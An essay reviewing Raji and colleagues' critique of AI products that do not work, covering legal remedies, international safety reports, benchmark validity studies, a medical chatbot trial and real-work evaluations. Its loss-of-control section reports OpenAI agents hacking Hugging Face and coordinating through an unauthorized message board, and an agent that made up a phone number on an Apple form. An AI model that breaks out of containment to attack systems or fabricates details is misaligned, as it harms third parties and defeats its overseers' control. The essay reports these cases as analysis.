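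The cases do prove that all these kinds of failure happen, including in hospitals, police departments and welfare offices. That is nearly enough to support the main recommendation of Raji and colleagues, which is to check whether a product works before debating how to use it. Checking is sensible whenever failure is a real possibility and would be serious. For example, a hospital has good reason to want a trial of a sepsis program before buying it, even if it doesn't know how often AI fails in general.

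### Remedies in existing law

Raji and colleagues see a legal advantage in focusing on whether products work. Governments are still arguing about what ethical AI requires, but US law has long dealt with broken and falsely advertised products.

The most direct remedy is the law on deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A product that doesn't work is a good target for an unfairness case because it has few benefits to weigh against the injury.

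Buyers can also rely on warranties. A seller who makes a specific promise about a product is generally bound by it, and the law adds some promises, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. But sellers can often disclaim these, and they mainly protect the buyer of an AI system, often a police department or hospital, rather than the suspect or patient the system harms.

Product liability law fills some of that gap, because anyone injured by a defective product can sue, even if they didn't buy it. But Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Courts had doubted whether software was a "product", and most software failures had cost people money without injuring them.

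The claim no longer holds for software built into a machine. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The verdict fits the analysis of Raji and colleagues, who had expected software inside a physical product to be the easier case. It is less help to someone harmed by a program that only produces scores.

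All of these remedies depend on a standard for what the product should do. Epic's program shows how hard it can be to find one, because a claim that is accurate by the company's own definition is difficult to challenge as deceptive.

### Regulators and the international safety reports

The FTC brought a much clearer case in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Workado said it had developed the program using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. If so, this was also a problem of external validity, because the company sold the detector for kinds of text it wasn't built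 for.

Workado settled, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3–0, on August 28, 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC announced that Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for several years. Raji and colleagues recommended this kind of action, but the FTC did not mention their paper in either of its announcements, and its power over deceptive advertising is much older than the paper.

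The paper directly influenced the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in 2024. The report has a section on "product functionality issues" and reprints the paper's taxonomy, though with "Conceptually Impossible" misprinted as "Conceptually Possible". Raji was one of the report's writers, so the reprint is only weak evidence that other experts had independently adopted her taxonomy.

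The interim report applied the taxonomy to general-purpose AI, which the 2022 paper had hardly discussed. Its main example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Some lawyers used it in their practice because of this score, and faced professional consequences when it produced false citations. Researchers later found that the model ranked much lower against first-time test takers alone. The interim report treats misunderstandings like this as a cause of other failures, because people who overestimate a system give it work it can't do.

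It also points out that what is possible can change. Language models once had no information about events after their training, and developers reduced that problem by letting them look things up. This complicates the "practically impossible" category in general, because a task may belong there only until somebody finds better data or a better method.

Later editions dropped the taxonomy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a table of three kinds of unreliability: made-up information, failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as outdated facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has five, adding failures in using tools and failures between AI agents that work together. These lists fit current systems better, but they cover only mistakes that a system makes, so they leave out false advertising by companies and tasks that no system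 could do. The 2025 edition still discusses both problems in its text and lists misconceptions about what models can do as a main cause of unreliability.

According to the 2026 edition, AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, but they still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks, and no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses.

### Fears of losing control

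In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", and many experts would have agreed. Two years later the interim report still found broad agreement that the general-purpose systems known at the time posed no significant risk of this kind, because their abilities were so limited.

That judgment now looks outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days and used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AI agents have also improved quickly at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In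 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, at a high effort setting, in the release announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The 2026 safety report uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and the attack was not one of them. But the report also lists the abilities an AI system would need to cause such a case, including evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and agents that organize an attack lasting several days have at least some of these abilities. It is reasonable to worry about loss of control before every condition for it is in place.

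A defender of the 2022 paper could correctly classify the attack as a functionality failure. OpenAI meant to contain its agents and didn't, which fits the "missing safety features" type. The 2026 safety report similarly groups loss of control with unreliability under "Risks from malfunctions". This classification supports the advice to check that a product works, provided the check includes the safeguards.

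But it does not show that the fear was premature. The smoke alarm was dangerous because its sensor was bad at recognizing a wave, whereas the danger from OpenAI's agents came from their skill at breaking into computers. Making the agents more capable without better containment would have made the problem worse. If "doesn't work" covers both cases, a buyer who learns that a system has failed still has to find out whether it could do too little or too much.

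## Later measurements of what benchmark scores predict

Raji and colleagues presented little data in 2021 on how well a benchmark score predicts anything outside the benchmark. Other researchers have since collected a good deal by retraining old model designs on new datasets, correlating scores across many benchmarks, running a trial with chatbot users and giving AI real work to do. No measurement could refute the 2021 thesis, because it is about what a dataset can measure in principle. But the thesis would matter much less in practice if scores on a few arbitrary datasets predicted performance nearly everywhere.

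### Rankings across datasets

ImageNet's makers chose its categories without a theory of vision, so other categories might have led researchers to prefer other models. Salaudeen and Hardt tested this in *ImageNot* (2024) by building a dataset the same size as the contest version of ImageNet but different in almost every other way. Its 1,000 categories, with 1,000 images each, are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet lacks. The images come from a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, and a program sorted them by comparing the captions with dictionary definitions. Because nobody checked the labels, far more of them are wrong than in ImageNet.

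Salaudeen and Hardt then trained image classifiers from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012), which started the deep learning boom, to ConvNeXt (2022). They knew the ImageNet ranking and might have steered the results toward it, so they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and ImageNet accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in ImageNot accuracy (R² = 0.98). The accuracies themselves were very different, with the best design getting about 85% of the test images right on ImageNet and about 50% on ImageNot.

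Wrong labels can lower every score without changing how the programs rank. Suppose two programs would score 90% and 80% on a perfectly labeled test. If 30% of the labels are random, they will score about 63% and 56%.

This is good evidence that ImageNet's arbitrary categories did little harm to its main use of finding better designs. It also supports the 2021 paper's warning against treating a score like 85% as a measure of vision. But the designs span ten years of rapid progress, so most of the gaps between them are large. Two with nearly equal scores swapped ranks on CIFAR-10, though the difference was within the margin of error. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained each design on the new images, whereas a hospital that buys a trained model needs to know how that model will do on the hospital's scans. ImageNot still consists of web pictures, and Liao and colleagues had found that better ImageNet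 models were not likely to do better on chest X-rays.

Moritz Hardt used results like these to defend benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that researchers game benchmarks and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he argues that benchmarks drove progress anyway, because rankings carried over from one dataset to another even when scores did not.

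Hardt thinks this defense is weaker for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, so nobody knows how much material like the test each model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because it saw more of it in training. Evaluators can correct for this by training every model on the same test-like material before the test. Grading is harder to fix. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers turn to other models as judges, but these favor their own answers. Once a new model is as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

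Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, which drops A to fourth on that task and to an average place of 2. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. GLUE avoids this problem by averaging scores instead of places, but tasks with widely spread scores then count for more in the ranking. Hardt's defense therefore works better for single-task contests like ImageNet's than for the language benchmarks that Raji and colleagues also criticized.

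### Correlations across benchmarks

A language model can take dozens of benchmarks without retraining, so researchers can check whether benchmarks with different names give different information. The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human test scores. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in French and history, a single hidden quantity may explain the pattern. With one such factor, and everything on a standard scale, the model is:

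x = λg + e

Here x is a pupil's score on one test, g is the pupil's level on the hidden factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and e is the part of the score specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A general factor is one that accounts for much of the shared variation across many tests.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard of language models as it stood on July 6, 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 that had scores on most of the twelve benchmarks, but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all of them.

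In an analysis that allowed for three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share (the common variance). Newer models scored higher on this factor, and release date explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the size of that fall is very uncertain because there were so few configurations.

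Four of the twelve are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. A company choosing a model would want to know whether they add anything to the academic tests. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%.

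The improvement was small, and it appeared on the eight academic benchmarks too. It also reversed when Zhu replaced linear prediction models with tree-based ones, which predict by sorting cases into branches and fit these data worse. The twelve benchmarks probably contain a little more information than one number does, but this is weak evidence of a separate ability to do paid work.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labeled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Except for summarization, however, benchmarks with different ability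 labels often agreed as well as benchmarks with the same label.

Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly with others that had the same label, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, and some pairs hardly agreed at all. This doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, because "bias" covers several things that need not go together. Desai and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the point that without a precise definition of the concept, nobody can tell a bad measurement from a disagreement about what the word means. Still, a developer's report that a new model is less biased may be true on only one benchmark.

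Developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark. In one of its questions, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy did rank models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Scoring methods also affected rankings, since benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when the benchmarks had different labels.

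The labels worked better for refusal. Some researchers suspected that models with good refusal scores were simply too cautious, so they designed benchmarks for "over-refusal", the refusal of harmless requests. Models that did better on refusal did tend to do worse on over-refusal.

### What a general factor implies

All twelve of Zhu's benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average, although different people had made them for different purposes. A model that leads on one mixture of tasks will therefore usually do well on another, and to that extent a general benchmark does measure something general. The choice of tasks is thus less important than Raji and colleagues implied with the museum comparison in their 2021 paper, which suggests that a haphazard collection of tasks gives a haphazard score.

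The shared factor behind these scores isn't necessarily understanding or intelligence. Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in an earlier set of language model scores was apparently a stand-in for model size. Zhu points out that the trend with release date includes real progress, since newer models have better data and training. The factor may well reflect ability, but the correlations don't show which ability. Benchmark makers often don't show which ability their tests measure either. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

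Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model's score fell by 30 points whenever a user left out an important fact, the correlations between benchmarks would stay the same.

Buyers usually choose between models of about the same age, so the trend with release date helps them little. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164, but Claude led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

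### A trial of medical chatbots

Comparing benchmarks with one another can't show whether they predict success elsewhere. Raji and other colleagues took up that question for medicine in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argued that exam questions can't measure clinical ability because real cases call for more complicated decisions and doctors' exams leave out much of what nurses and other staff know. Raji told the magazine that researchers use medical exams because they are the easiest tests to get. She suggested starting from what clinicians do, by interviewing them, collecting real queries from pilot projects and obtaining usage data from hospitals. That same year, she joined Laura Weidinger and others in proposing a full science of AI evaluation.

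Raji also co-wrote *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, in which Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out that a licensing exam checks the basic knowledge people need before practicing medicine. Examiners can assume that a human candidate knows how to talk with a worried patient, but nobody should assume the same of a language model just because it passed the exam.

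Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

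The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a language model play the patient in a further set of conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Part of the trouble was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A relevant condition came up in the models' responses in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described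 the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models' scores on exam questions did little to predict how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard.

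The researchers assigned people at random, so the trial is strong evidence that these chatbots did not help the public with these scenarios. This supports Raji's argument that exam scores are a bad basis for giving such systems to patients. It doesn't show that the exam questions fail to measure medical knowledge, which the models clearly had. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so finding out whether people now get better results would require repeating the trial. The participants were also reading about an illness they did not have.

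Other medical evidence is more favorable to benchmarks. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with scores on medical question benchmarks. The correlation was 0.59, which is moderate but much lower than the benchmarks' correlations with one another. Choosing the model with the higher exam score is therefore better than choosing at random, but a hospital can't tell from the score whether either model is good enough.

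Doctors may also get more from a model than the public does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians whose work included skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with a model's help. They became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. They were not told in their invitations that some of its answers or citations were wrong.

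### Observations of real work

In 2021, Raji and colleagues worried almost entirely about scores that make AI look better than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores can also make it look worse. Benchmarks overstate ability because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, and because real tasks are messier. They understate ability when an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, fails for an incidental reason, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. Benchmarks also usually run on small budgets, since evaluators can't afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks.

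Kapoor and colleagues instead gave an agent a single real job, writing a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once, avoidably, because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. An ordinary benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure.

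The researchers read the agent's logs and inspected the app, and found other problems that a simple pass would have hidden. The agent had made up a phone number for one of Apple's forms, and the app's sound switch did nothing. Their method resembles the error analysis that Raji and colleagues recommended in 2021. A single success shows that the agent can do the job, but not how often it would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models. They want to use the tests alongside benchmarks, mainly as an early warning of what AI may soon do routinely.

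Epoch AI has given models its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in the October 2026 round the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index.

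So a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff. But Epoch is one organization with its own kinds of work, and other testers have chosen different tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology, though the researchers called it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate.

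"Real work" is no better defined than "language understanding", so anyone who tests it still has to choose the tasks. The benchmarks reflect a broad improvement that also appears in paid work, where Remote Labor Index scores have risen steeply. But an employer choosing between two leading models will learn more from trying both on its own tasks than from comparing their benchmark scores.
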